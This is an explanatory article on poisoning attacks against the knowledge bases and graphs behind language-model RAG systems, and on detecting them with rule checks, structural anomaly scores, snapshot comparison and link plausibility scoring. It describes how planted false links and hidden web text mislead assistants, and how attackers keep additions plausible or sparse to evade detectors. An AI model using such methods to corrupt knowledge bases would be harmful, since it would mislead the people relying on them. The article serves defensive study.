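# Anomaly detection and audits for poisoned knowledge bases used by language-model systems

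## How language-model systems use knowledge bases, and how false links get in

A knowledge base is the store of documents or facts that a language-model system consults when it answers a question. Companies attach one to a model because the model's training ended on a fixed date and never included their internal files. Changing the store changes the system's answers, which makes them easy to update but also lets anyone who can write to the store alter them. Security researchers call it poisoning when someone does this deliberately with false or manipulative content. Anomaly detection and audits are attempts to find that content after it has been added.

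### From documents to a graph of facts

Most systems connect the model to the store by retrieval-augmented generation (RAG): software fetches material that bears on the question and gives it to the model together with the question. The name goes back to Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They took a copy of Wikipedia, cut it into 21 million chunks of 100 words, and computed an embedding for each chunk, meaning a list of numbers that represents the text so that a computer can measure similarity. The question gets an embedding too. A retriever then picks the handful of chunks that match it best, and a generator (the language model) writes the answer with those chunks in front of it. For a question x, an answer y and a retrieved chunk z, one version of their system computes

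p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z), summed over the top k chunks.

Here p(z | x) is how well the chunk matches the question, and p(y | x, z) is how likely the model is to give that answer after reading the chunk. The formula has no term for whether the chunk is true. Systems today mostly paste the chunks into the prompt and skip the sum, but they don't account for whether the chunks are true either.

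The model's knowledge from training offers some protection. Lewis and colleagues' system still answered 11.8% of questions correctly on one benchmark when none of the retrieved documents contained the answer, presumably from memory. This helps with facts about Wikipedia subjects, but not with a company's private part numbers, which the model has never seen.

GraphRAG replaces the pile of chunks with a knowledge graph, in which entities are nodes and the relations between them are links. Edge, Trinh and colleagues (2024), in *From Local to Global*, describe the version that Microsoft released as open-source software. It works roughly like this:

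1. Software splits the documents into chunks, in their tests of 600 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), with an overlap of 100.
2. A language model reads each chunk, lists the important entities and the relationships between them, and writes a short description of each.
3. Software merges the results. Entities with exactly the same name become one node, and repeated mentions of a relationship become one link with a higher weight.
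4. An algorithm groups closely connected nodes into communities, and the model writes a summary of each community.
5. When a question arrives, the model answers from this index. Broad questions go to the community summaries.

For narrower questions, the system looks up the part of the graph around the relevant entities. *GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking how to mitigate the malware Stuxnet. The retriever finds a link from Stuxnet to a technique called DLL injection, follows another from there to a countermeasure, and passes both links to the model, along with related text and summaries.

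In step 2, the model turns text into statements of fact. Edge and colleagues give a sample passage about an invented chipmaker, NeoChip, which "was acquired by Quantum Systems in 2016" and has just gone public. From this the model extracts the statement that Quantum Systems owned NeoChip from 2016 until it went public. This inference is sensible, but no sentence in the passage states it, and Edge and colleagues acknowledge that extracted relationships may not appear explicitly in the text. An auditor will therefore sometimes find no sentence that states a link, even when the link is sound. Auditors also have many links to check. A set of podcast transcripts of about a million tokens produced a graph of 8,564 nodes and 20,691 links.

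The standard form for a link is a triple, (head entity, relation, tail entity). Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Safety*, define a knowledge graph as a set of entities, a set of relations and a set of such triples. To answer a question, the retriever selects a relevant subgraph, and the model writes an answer from the question and that subgraph. In the paper's example, the graph holds (Manchester By The Sea, filmPlace, Manchester), (Manchester, locatedIn, Massachusetts) and (Massachusetts, stateOf, United States), so the system correctly answers that the film *Manchester by the Sea* was shot in the United States. Adding the single false link (Manchester, cityOf, England) can change the answer to the United Kingdom, even though every other link in the chain leading to that answer is true.

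Suppose a maker of gas-handling equipment keeps a graph of its parts, materials, suppliers and approvals. The graph has 1,000,000 links, and someone has fabricated 50 of them. One is (Valve V12, approved for, oxygen service). V12 is a real valve in the catalogue, and many other valves are genuinely approved for oxygen service, so the relation and the tail entity are both ordinary. When an engineer asks the assistant which valves can go into an oxygen line, the retriever fetches the links around "oxygen service", and the assistant includes V12 in its answer. Many materials burn far more readily in oxygen than in air, so a valve that wasn't designed or cleaned for oxygen can catch fire.

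### Two ways in

The simplest way to get that link into the graph is to edit the graph directly. An insider with editing rights can do this, and so can an outsider with a stolen account. In public graphs such as Wikidata, which volunteers edit, an attacker doesn't need to steal an account. Zhao and colleagues modelled an attacker who can add a few triples but can't delete or change anything, and who uses only entities and relations already in the graph, because new names are more likely to attract attention. The V12 link fits these limits. The retriever picked up at least one planted triple for over 90% of the questions under attack, but the final answer wasn't always wrong, because the models sometimes ignored planted triples that contradicted what they had learned in training. The V12 link wouldn't contradict anything the models had learned in training.

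Write access of this kind can be exposed by accident. In early 2026 the security firm Codewall ran an automated agent against Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consultancy McKinsey. According to The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours*, the agent found a flaw that let it inject commands into the production database, and it gained read and write access within two hours. The database held 3.68 million document chunks, the whole knowledge base behind Lilli's answers. Nobody reported any tampering with them, and McKinsey fixed the flaws within a day of hearing about them. Codewall sells such testing, and an independent analyst cited by The Decoder thinks the firm's account overstates what it demonstrated. The case is therefore evidence only that a knowledge base can be left open to outside changes.

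An agent's memory is a more awkward case because the agent itself writes to it. Some assistants keep notes between sessions and later retrieve them as facts. IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes a demonstration by the security company Forcepoint in which a travel assistant read a web page containing text hidden from human readers. The assistant stored a fake booking provider as a trusted fact and recommended it when a user later asked for travel advice. The attacker had no account on the system and relied on the agent's permission to write to its own memory.

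The other route is to add false text to the source documents that the system indexes, which the extractor then turns into false links. *GraphRAG under Fire* studies this kind of attack, and *KEPo* (2026) describes another in which planted text becomes poisoned nodes and relations during graph construction. In the valve example, the attacker might put a fake supplier bulletin in a folder that the indexer reads every night.

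Liang and colleagues found that a poisoning method built for ordinary RAG worked less well on graph systems. On a general-knowledge dataset, its success rate was 88.4% against ordinary RAG and 57.6% against GraphRAG, and the rate also dropped on their other three datasets. They give two reasons. When true and false statements appear in the same stretch of text, the extracting model tends to keep the true one. The retriever also favours relations between well-connected entities, while a lone false statement usually involves an obscure one. An attack the same team designed for graphs overcame both obstacles and reached success rates of up to 98%.

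That figure should not be applied to every system. He (2026), in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, tested both kinds of attack on an assistant for UK building regulations, a setting much closer to the parts graph. Ordinary planted passages succeeded on 33 of 150 questions. Poison aimed at the graph succeeded on 22, or about 15%, which is still a lot for safety questions. Some of the gap between the two studies comes from scoring. He counted a success only if the answer lacked the correct value, contained the attacker's value and was not a refusal, while one of Liang's group's two measures counts any wrong answer.

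A second result from the same thesis matters more for cleanup. He tested LightRAG, an open-source graph system whose descriptions of entities and relations do not record which document they came from. He set a filter to withhold the text of any document missing from an approved list, then deliberately left a legitimate amendment off that list. The amendment's wording still reached the model through the graph descriptions in 14 of the 16 measurable cases. Poisoned text got through the same way, so blocking a bad document may leave its false link in place.

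### What has happened outside research

Most of the real cases involve the open web, where the "knowledge base" is whatever a chatbot's search tool finds. The best known is a test by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV. The Star's *When 'poisoned' AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) reports that a Chinese chatbot recommended a nonexistent wristband called Apollo 9 and credited it with "quantum-entanglement sensors". According to China Media Project (2026), an industry insider, at CCTV's request, used openly sold software to invent the product and publish reviews by fictional customers and experts. One popular chatbot was recommending the device within hours, and several platforms were doing so three days later. In August, Caixin Global (2026) described the risk from such manipulation as growing sharply. The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation*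 gives prices of roughly $520 to $4,765 for a three-month subscription to tools for this manipulation, and mentions one provider that claimed more than 200 clients.

Planting false content doesn't always work. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports on researchers who posted about a made-up concept on sites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools repeated it within a week, but they mostly didn't pick up the researchers' other topics, probably because those had to compete with existing coverage. The Cipher Brief points to research in which thinly covered subjects are more vulnerable, and a newly invented concept has no other coverage. This is a problem for private graphs, where one link is often the only statement anywhere about a given part.

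States have also taken an interest. In June 2026 Bloomberg reviewed 73 leaked documents from a sanctioned Moscow firm. According to The Cipher Brief's summary, they set out a plan for a network of Wikipedia-style reference sites, media outlets and fake think tanks to shape what AI systems treat as reliable. The documents are good evidence of intent, but they don't show how many AI answers changed.

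Microsoft (2026) counted attempts to poison agent memory. In 60 days of links in email traffic, it found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, written to make an assistant remember a business as a trusted source. The companies had hidden most of them behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. All 31 were real businesses promoting themselves, and Microsoft saw no hackers or scammers among them. The prompts' effectiveness varied by assistant and over time. In November 2026, IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* quoted a threat analyst at the security firm Conscia, who said that attackers were not yet using memory poisoning broadly and that most demonstrations came from researchers. The two accounts are broadly consistent if "attackers" means criminals and not self-promoting companies.

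Standards bodies and platforms are taking the problem seriously. SC Media reports that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, includes data and model poisoning and weaknesses in embeddings in its 2026 list of the ten main risks for language-model applications. Google's spam rules now cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search results, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*. Neither the list nor the rules show how many incidents have occurred.

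None of these reports describes a fabricated link in a company's own knowledge graph, and the rate of such links in private graphs is unknown. Attackers may not have tried yet, or they may have done it without anyone noticing. Apollo 9 became public because CCTV planted it and then broadcast the fact, and its specifications were absurd anyway. A false oxygen approval would look plausible, and the attacker would not announce it.

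### Fabrications, errors and stale facts

A graph of a million links will contain many wrong ones that nobody planted. Zhao and colleagues name two ordinary causes, noisy extraction and faulty entity linking. In the parts graph, noisy extraction might turn a 25 mm inlet into a 52 mm one, and faulty entity linking might attach a fact about Valve V21 to Valve V12. Other links were once true but stay in the graph after an approval lapses or a supplier closes. This problem is acute in building regulations, because several official editions of one provision can coexist. When He asked which legal instrument a value belonged to, the system failed to name the governing one on both test questions, even though no attacker was involved.

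Unlike these errors, a fabricated link is chosen deliberately. Ordinary errors are most common where extraction is difficult, as with bad scans and ambiguous names, and many are easy to spot. Someone who plants a link will choose a question that matters and try to make the link look like those around it. A detector can therefore do very well on ordinary errors but poorly on fabrications. The triple alone doesn't show which kind of error it is. For example, (Valve V12, approved for, oxygen service) could be a fabrication, a mix-up with V21 or an approval that expired last spring, and only provenance or an outside check can show which.

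Security practice also divides defences into preventive controls, which keep bad data out, and detective controls, which look for bad data already in the store. Among preventive controls, He advises organisations to admit documents only through an authenticated, logged process before indexing. The experts in IT Pro suggest several more, including multi-factor authentication and giving each agent as few write permissions as possible. A company needs detective controls even if its preventive controls are good, because preventive controls do nothing about links that arrived before they were installed and don't stop an insider with legitimate access. The filter in He's experiments shows another limit of preventive controls. It removed documents that were missing from the approved list without judging their content, so a false document on the list would have passed.

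### Why most alarms are false

Three quantities describe how well a detector works. The *detection rate* is the share of poisoned items that it flags, and the miss rate is the share that it doesn't. The *false positive rate* is the share of sound items that it flags by mistake. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are poisoned. People tend to quote the detection rate, but when precision is low, most of the flags that someone has to read are false alarms.

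Suppose the parts company buys a detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%. Both numbers look respectable. Run over the whole graph, and treating every link that nobody fabricated as sound, it gives this:

| | Fabricated links | Sound links | All links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 19,999 | 20,044 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 979,951 | 979,956 |
| Total | 50 | 999,950 | 1,000,000 |

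Only 45 of the 20,044 flags are fabricated links, a precision of about 0.2%, so a reviewer reads some 445 flags for each one found. At five minutes a flag, the review takes about 1,670 hours, most of a working year for one person, and five fabricated links still remain in the graph afterwards. Some of the other 19,999 flags will be ordinary errors worth fixing, which makes the review a little more worthwhile.

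The cause is the base rate, the share of all links that someone fabricated, here 1 in 20,000. If π is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then

precision = dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π)).

When π is tiny, false alarms far outnumber correct flags. Raising d to 100% would barely help, since precision would still be only about 0.25%. For half the flags to be correct with d at 90%, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0045%, or one in 22,000 sound links.

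The same formula explains why a detector can look much better in a laboratory test than in service, even though the detector itself hasn't changed. On a test set of 500 poisoned and 500 sound links, this detector would flag 450 poisoned links and 10 sound ones, a precision of 98%. The share of poison in the test set is therefore the first thing to check when reading a precision figure for a poisoning detector.

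The detector can still help on the parts graph if reviewers have time to check the links it flags. Its list of 20,044 links includes 45 fabricated ones, while reviewers could expect to find only one in a random sample of the same size.

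## Rule checks and structural anomaly detection on knowledge graphs

In the parts company's graph, a detector with a false positive rate of 2% produced 20,044 flags for 45 fabricated links. Rule checks are usually worth running first, because a rule flags only links that break a written condition, and a reviewer can see at once which one. They also run quickly over a million links. But they can't detect a false link that satisfies every condition.

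### Checking links against rules

The conditions come from a schema, a list of the entity types and relations that a graph may contain. For each relation, the schema gives the types allowed at either end. "Approved for", for example, has to run from a piece of equipment to a service, meaning a fluid and a way of using it. The link (Valve V12, approved for, Rotterdam) breaks this condition because Rotterdam is a city. The fabricated link (Valve V12, approved for, oxygen service) satisfies it. Other common rules have the same blind spot:

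| Rule | What it flags | What it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Entity type | V12 approved for Rotterdam | V12 approved for oxygen service |
| Allowed values | V12 with pressure class PN 17, which doesn't exist | V12 with class PN 40 when the true class is PN 16 |
| One value only | V12 with two inlet diameters | V12 with one inlet diameter, which is wrong |
| Date order | An approval that expired before its date of issue | An invented approval with sensible dates |

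The one-value rule can flag two conflicting inlet diameters, but it doesn't show which one is false. It also misses the attack if the attacker overwrote the true value, because only one value remains.

For graphs stored as triples, the standard language for such rules is SHACL (Shapes Constraint Language), which the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2017. A SHACL "shape" names the entities it applies to, such as everything of type Valve, and lists conditions on their links. A validator checks those entities and reports the entity, relation, offending value and severity for each violation, without deleting anything.

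Wikidata attaches similar constraints to its properties, its name for relations. Editors can register exceptions, and the software generally lets them save a statement that violates a constraint, with a warning. The constraints therefore mostly detect violations rather than prevent them.

Older schema languages can mislead people who expect a declaration to work as a test. In RDF Schema, declaring that "approved for" leads to a service lets a reasoning program infer that anything linked to by "approved for" is a service. Given (Valve V12, approved for, Rotterdam), the program will infer that Rotterdam is a service and may store that as a new fact. If the company runs this program before the SHACL check, Rotterdam has the required type and the link passes. The check should therefore run on the data as people entered it.

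Rules also need a fixed set of relations and reliable entity types. In a GraphRAG index, the relation between two entities is often a short free-text description, so the company first has to map these descriptions to that set. The entity types may come from the same language model that read the poisoned document. Anyone who can edit links may also be able to edit types, and could then change Rotterdam's type to "service" by hand.

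A more useful rule requires supporting facts. The company could require every approval to have a certificate number, an issuing body and an expiry date. A link from V12 to oxygen service without these details would then fail the check. An attacker who knows the rule can invent all three, but a reviewer can look up the certificate number.

For the building-regulations assistant, he went further and checked the graph against a frozen table of correct answers from the official text. Each entry has a subject, a relation, a comparator, a value and a unit. This check can catch a plausible wrong value, which a list of allowed values can't, but only for the provisions the table covers. It also examines only links, not the descriptions that let poisoned text past his document filter. How well the check works by itself is unclear because he combined it with two other layers of defence, and they interacted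 so strongly that he couldn't isolate each one's contribution.

Type rules offer little protection against an attack that preserves entity types. *LogicPoison* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one that corrupts the logical connections in a graph while the surface text stays plausible, and a type rule would probably not catch it. Across several benchmarks, the attack significantly reduced answer quality and was stealthier than earlier attacks. Xiao and colleagues conclude that GraphRAG's security depends on the integrity of the graph's topology, meaning which entities connect to which. Structural detectors examine those connections directly.

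### Odd neighbourhoods

*Graph-based Anomaly Detection and Description* (2014), a survey of the field, defines the task for a single snapshot of a graph as finding the nodes, links or substructures that are "few and different" or that deviate significantly from the patterns in the rest of the graph. This does not require anyone to specify in advance what an error looks like.

The simplest feature is a node's degree, the number of links it has. A program can calculate the usual range for each entity type and flag the nodes outside it. Degree is worth checking because some attacks change a graph's local structure to make the retriever rank certain nodes as more important, as *Making Theft Useless* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. However, this check would probably miss a false oxygen approval for V12, which adds only one link. If V12 had 99 links before, it now has 100, and many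 sound valves will have more.

OddBall, which Akoglu and colleagues proposed in 2010, looks at the links around a node as well as the number of its neighbours. It works like this:

1. For each node, take its *egonet*: the node, its direct neighbours and all the links among them.
2. Count the nodes N and the links E in the egonet.
3. Plot ln E against ln N for every node in the graph and fit a straight line.
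4. Score each node by how far it lies above or below the line.

OddBall examines each node's egonet, which consists of the node, its neighbours and all the links among them. In many real networks, the number of links E in an egonet follows a power law in the number of nodes N, E ∝ N^α, with α between 1 and 2. The lower end corresponds to a star, where the neighbours have no links to each other, so E = N − 1 and grows roughly in proportion to N. The upper end corresponds to a clique, where every node is linked to every other, so E = N(N − 1)/2 and grows roughly as N². Most egonets fall in between, and OddBall flags nodes whose egonets are unusually close to a star or a clique.

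Zhu, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *BinarizedAttack*, give the calculation in full. The fitted line is

ln E = β₀ + β₁ ln N,

so the predicted number of links for an egonet of N nodes is Ê = e^β₀ · N^β₁. The anomaly score is

S = [max(E, Ê) / min(E, Ê)] · ln(|E − Ê| + 1).

The first factor is the larger of the actual and predicted counts divided by the smaller. The second grows slowly with the absolute gap between them, so large egonets don't automatically dominate the list.

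Suppose the parts graph has β₀ = 0 and β₁ = 1.2. An egonet of 100 nodes should then have 100^1.2 ≈ 251 links. V12's egonet has 100 nodes and 260 links. The false link adds "oxygen service" as the 101st node. If that node already had links to five of V12's other neighbours, the egonet gains six links in total.

| Egonet | Nodes | Links | Predicted links | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V12 before the false link | 100 | 260 | 251 | 2.4 |
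| V12 after the false link | 101 | 266 | 254 | 2.7 |
| A perfect star | 100 | 99 | 251 | 12.8 |
| A perfect clique | 100 | 4,950 | 251 | 166.6 |

The star and the clique stand out, but V12's score hardly changes. If "oxygen service" had no links to V12's other neighbours, the egonet would gain only one link and the score would fall to 2.1, so V12 would look slightly more normal than it did before the fabrication.

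A more basic problem with using this version of OddBall on a knowledge graph is that it treats the graph as simple and unweighted. It uses only whether two nodes are linked and ignores the names of the relations. The triples (Valve V12, approved for, oxygen service) and (Valve V12, prohibited in, oxygen service) therefore produce identical egonets and scores.

OddBall could still find cruder attacks. A fake supplier linked to 300 parts that are unrelated to each other would form a near-star, and a batch of invented entities that all refer to one another would form a near-clique. A version for weighted graphs compares an egonet's total weight with its number of links, and *A Survey on Social Media Anomaly Detection* (2016) describes it as a way to find nodes with extremely intensive interactions. This version may suit GraphRAG, because one strategy in Liang and colleagues' attack was to repeat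 existing relations, which raised the weight of their links. An unusually heavy link could be a sign of such repetition, though a popular product will also have heavy links.

Anyone using the scores should first check that the graph follows the power law. *Needles in a haystack* (2025), which uses OddBall to look for insider trading, does this by fitting four laws to the trading data. All four exponents fall within their expected ranges, including 1.52 for the law relating links to nodes. A parts catalogue might well fail this check. Every valve has the same dozen fields, while a steel grade can have links to thousands of parts, so one line through both could fit neither. Fitting a separate line for each entity type would probably help. The scores are also unreliable if someone shapes the graph to evade detection. Zhu and colleagues showed that an attacker who can change a limited number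 of links can lower the scores of chosen nodes.

### Links between distant parts of the graph

A fabricated fact in a knowledge graph is a link, so it makes sense to score links as well as nodes. Community methods do this by finding densely connected groups and flagging whatever connects them. The 2014 survey describes computer security research that treated an intrusion as entry into a community where the intruder doesn't belong. Machines whose removal would split the communication network matched known intrusion attempts well.

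The same survey describes a way to measure this that Sun and colleagues proposed in 2005. A random walker starts at a node, moves to a random neighbour at each step, and with some fixed probability jumps back to the start. The nodes it visits often are close to the starting node. The method scores a node by averaging this closeness over all pairs of its neighbours. A low average means that the neighbours belong to separate communities and the node connects them.

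For a single link, *Outlier Edge Detection Using Random Graph Generation Models and Applications* (2016) compares the number of links between two sets of nodes, one around each end, with the number that a random graph would have. A simplified calculation shows how this plays out for V12. Count link ends, so that a graph of 1,000,000 links has 2,000,000 of them. If V12's neighbours account for 2,000 and the neighbours of "oxygen service" for 10,000, random wiring would give about

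2,000 × 10,000 / 2,000,000 = 10

links between the two groups. A count of zero would be suspicious. But V12's alloy, seal material and supplier also have links to valves with genuine oxygen approvals, so the real count is likely to be well above 10, and the false link looks like a normal connection between two related parts of the catalogue.

This method is more likely to catch some other fabrications. The false link in Zhao and colleagues' film example, (Manchester, cityOf, England), joins a group of nodes about Massachusetts to one about England, and there may be few other links between them. But correct links can also join separate groups, and they tend to be valuable because people build knowledge graphs largely to answer questions that cross from one subject to another. When the company sells its first valve for a new industry, the approval will be such a link, and a reviewer will have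 to look at it.

An older method in the survey seems better suited to plausible fabrications. In 2007 Eberle and Holder looked for patterns that are almost the same as a common one, reasoning that an intruder who wants to blend in will make only a few changes. Their scores rise when a pattern is infrequent and when few changes would make it normal. In the parts graph, nearly every valve with an oxygen approval might also have links to a cleaning procedure and a compatible lubricant. V12 has the approval but no cleaning procedure, which is the kind of near match the method looks for. OddBall would miss it because it ignores the names of the relations. Eberle and Holder's method assumes that each anomaly is all insertion, all deletion or all modification, so it can miss a mixture. It would also flag every genuine valve whose cleaning procedure was left out by mistake, though those omissions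 are worth finding in an oxygen catalogue.

### Neural detectors

A graph neural network is a model that learns about each node partly from its neighbours. Detectors of this type don't need anyone to choose features such as N and E. The most common design flags whatever the network reconstructs badly:

1. Each node starts with a list of numbers for its attributes, such as a valve's size, material and pressure class.
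2. The network mixes each node's numbers with those of its neighbours and compresses the result into a short embedding.
3. From the embeddings alone, it tries to rebuild the original attributes and links. Training adjusts the network until it does this well for most of the graph.
4. The reconstruction error becomes the anomaly score.

In the detector DOMINANT, the score for node i is

sᵢ = α‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖ + (1 − α)‖aᵢ − âᵢ‖,

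where xᵢ is the node's list of attributes, aᵢ is its row of links (1 for a link, 0 for none), the hats mark the reconstructed versions and α sets the balance between them. Common patterns are easy to rebuild and rare ones aren't. Many valves with V12's material and size have oxygen approvals, so the network may well rebuild the false link too, with almost no error. If an attacker plants enough similar links, they become part of the pattern that the network learns.

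*EnGraph* (Shields, Doody and Sheehy, 2025) combines DOMINANT with two other neural detectors, AnomalyDAE and CoLA. CoLA belongs to a family of detectors that train a network to tell a node's own surroundings from another node's, then flag nodes that match their own surroundings poorly. Shields and colleagues point out that such detectors often need a manually set threshold and perform poorly when anomalies are very rare. Many also assume that anomalies differ a lot from normal data, though in practice they can be subtle.

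Labelled examples are scarce, so EnGraph creates its own. It generates artificial anomalies, averages the three detectors' scores, labels the highest-scoring nodes as anomalous and trains on those labels. Shields and colleagues report that, on graphs where fewer than 5% of nodes are anomalous, EnGraph scores up to 12% higher than the best competing methods on a measure that combines precision and detection rate. When the true share of anomalies is unknown, it labels the top 5% of nodes by default.

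If the parts graph had 200,000 nodes, that default would make EnGraph label 10,000 of them as anomalous. The 50 fabricated links touch at most 100 nodes, so the detector would learn from at least 9,900 labels that have nothing to do with fabrication.

The test graphs are also very different from a poisoned knowledge base. Shields and colleagues used 14, covering online shopping, social media, email and similar data. Nine had artificial anomalies or were entirely artificial. The rarest anomalies made up 0.04% of the 13,533 nodes in one graph, or about five nodes. Because the detectors score nodes, an alarm on V12 would leave a reviewer with 100 links to check.

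Few, if any, published studies test structural detectors on poisoned knowledge graphs, and recent work in related areas doesn't fill the gap. *TopoGuard* (2026) applies graph theory to poisoned RAG, targeting documents that are harmless individually but harmful in combination. However, it builds a new graph of text similarity for every question and doesn't examine a stored graph of facts. The detection rate of OddBall or DOMINANT against fabricated links is therefore unknown, and good results on shopping data are weak grounds for estimating it.

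### Comparing two snapshots

All the methods so far use the graph as it stands at one moment. A simpler check is to compare it with an older copy. Software saves a snapshot at regular intervals, in storage that the graph's editors can't write to, and lists the links that appeared, disappeared or changed since the last one.

Checking only new links makes every other detector more useful, because it raises the base rate of fabrications. Suppose 3,000 links are new this week and all 50 fabrications are among them. The detector with a 90% detection rate and a 2% false positive rate would flag 45 fabricated links and 59 sound ones. Its precision is about 43%, against 0.2% on the whole graph, and at five minutes a flag the review takes under nine hours. A patient attacker can undo much of this gain by adding one fabrication a week instead of 50 at once. Precision then drops to about 1.5%, although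 the weekly list still has only about 60 flags. Links that were false before the first snapshot never appear on the list.

Tracking only a few totals, such as the number of nodes and links, isn't enough, as an attack by Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025) shows in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*. They made small edits to source texts so that the extractor would have trouble telling when two mentions refer to the same entity. They aimed to damage the graph in general rather than plant a particular fact. Changing 60 words in a long article on the Russo-Ukrainian War cut the accuracy of Microsoft's GraphRAG from 95% to 50% and LightRAG's from 90% to 45%. They used only 20 to 30 questions per document, but drops of that size are hard to attribute to chance.

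To measure the damage to the graph itself, they used Jaccard similarity. For two sets A and B, it is the number of items in both divided by the number in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Identical sets score 1 and sets with nothing in common score 0. These are the results for four graphs, made with two systems from two texts:

| System and text | Nodes, before → after | Links, before → after | Node overlap (J) | Link overlap (J) |
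|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft GraphRAG, war article | 347 → 327 | 379 → 390 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, *The Little Prince* | 104 → 97 | 119 → 121 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| LightRAG, war article | 436 → 405 | 388 → 378 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| LightRAG, *The Little Prince* | 163 → 131 | 175 → 167 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

The link counts changed by less than 5% in every case. In the third row, an administrator watching the link count would have seen it fall by only ten, from 388 to 378. Wen and colleagues report that about 14% of the original links, or 56, survived. The other 332 disappeared and 322 new ones replaced them, so J = 56 / (388 + 378 − 56) ≈ 0.08.

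Node counts would have been only a slightly better signal. They fell by 6% to 7% in three graphs and by 20% in the fourth. Wen and colleagues explain their attack as splitting entities into several disconnected nodes, which should raise the count, but an alarm triggered by an increase would have missed the attack in all four graphs.

Filters that read the text didn't help much either. Wen and colleagues tried three, including one that uses a language model to check whether a passage is clean, and none found more than 12% of the altered passages. Monitoring the overlap between snapshots therefore seems reasonable, although overlap also falls without an attack.

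### Why a clean graph changes too

When a language model extracts a graph from the same documents twice, it doesn't produce the same graph. *ATOM* (2025) measured this on news articles about COVID-19, with the model's temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at zero. The overlap between the first run and two repeats was 0.21 and 0.22. When the software first broke the text into short statements with one piece of information each, overlap rose to 0.55 and 0.53. The comparison was stricter than usual because each fact also included a start date and an end date. Still, the 0.21 overlap on unpoisoned text is the same as the highest link overlap in Wen and colleagues' table of poisoned graphs.

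The fall in accuracy suggests that the attack did real damage, and the match between the two studies doesn't show otherwise, because they used different systems and texts. But Wen and colleagues didn't report how much their clean graphs changed when they ran the extraction again. Without that baseline, nobody can say how much of the drop to 0.08 came from the poison. A company that sees a low overlap has the same problem.

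Other measurements vary a lot. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) extracted claims from the same text three times and found average overlaps of 0.79 and 0.89 in two sets of trials, each with only about 25 claims. *From Document Silos to Process Intelligence* (2026) extracted entities from one document twice and got 94, then 91. With the temperature at zero, it got 83, then 86, and the descriptions also differed. According to the paper, the remaining variation may come from the service that runs the model, and an early difference may grow as later steps build on it.

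Even the high end of this range leaves a lot of noise. If the parts company re-extracts its graph and again gets a million links, an overlap of 0.8 means that about 111,000 of them are new, including the 50 fabrications. At an overlap of 0.22, about 639,000 are new and the comparison is nearly worthless. If nothing changed except the 50 additions, the overlap would be 0.99995. That score would look perfect, and only the list of new links would reveal the fabrications.

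The best remedy is to re-extract only the documents that have changed, which the indexer can identify by storing a fingerprint of each document, and to leave all other links alone. The company should also compare the old and new text of the changed documents. Wen and colleagues' 60 altered words might be easy to spot in a manual that nobody was supposed to have edited, but much harder in a web page that changes every day.

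If the facts are already in a database or another structured form, an ordinary program can build that part of the graph. *Reliable Graph-RAG for Codebases* (2026) notes that a parser produces the same graph every time from the same code, while a language model's output varies. The paper recommends repeating the model's indexing several times to measure this variation. The parts company could do this with a set of documents that it trusts. If five clean runs overlap with each other by 0.78 to 0.86 and the next run overlaps with them by only 0.60, someone should investigate. The company would need to measure the clean range again whenever it changed the model or prompt.

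A comparison can also treat two links as the same when they differ only in wording. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025), which extracted facts from a model's memory instead of from documents, found 1,060 entities in one run that had no exact match in another. For 152 of them, the other run contained an entity with nearly the same meaning, according to their embeddings. Matching by meaning would remove that noise, but it's risky for the facts that matter most here. "25 mm inlet" and "52 mm inlet" are worded almost identically, as are "approved for oxygen service" and "not approved for oxygen service". A loose match could treat either pair as unchanged, so numbers, part codes and negations still need an exact comparison.

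## Scoring each link for plausibility

Plausibility scoring, which researchers call knowledge-graph error detection, uses the names of relations, which OddBall ignores. A program gives every link in the graph a confidence score and sends the lowest-scoring ones to a reviewer. Nobody has to write rules for it, and many versions need no labelled examples of errors. The reviewer also gets single links to check instead of a valve with 100 of them. The main difficulty is that a false link can be plausible.

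### TransE

Many of these detectors build on TransE, a model that Bordes and colleagues introduced in 2013. TransE treats each entity as a point and each relation as an arrow. If a triple (h, r, t) is true, then starting at the head and following the relation's arrow should lead to the tail, so h + r ≈ t. The score is the distance by which it misses, which is the length of the vector h + r − t:

E(h, r, t) = ‖h + r − t‖.

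With two-dimensional vectors, this length is the square root of the sum of the two squared differences. Real models use more dimensions, often about 100.

Suppose that in the parts graph "approved for" is the arrow (2.0, −0.5), "oxygen service" is the point (3.1, 1.4) and Rotterdam is the point (−1.0, 4.0). Valve V30, which has a genuine oxygen approval, is at (1.0, 2.0), and V12 is at (1.1, 1.8).

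| Link | h + r | h + r − t | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| V30 approved for oxygen service (true) | (3.0, 1.5) | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.14 |
| V12 approved for Rotterdam (nonsense) | (3.1, 1.3) | (4.1, −2.7) | 4.91 |
| V12 approved for oxygen service (fabricated) | (3.1, 1.3) | (0.0, −0.1) | 0.10 |

The nonsense link stands out, but the fabricated one scores slightly better than the true one because V12 is close to V30. The two valves share an alloy and a seal material, and shared links like these tend to bring entities closer together.

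The positions come from training. The program starts with random vectors and makes a corrupted copy of each link by replacing the head or the tail with a random entity. It then adjusts the vectors to reduce

loss = max(0, γ + E(true link) − E(corrupted copy)),

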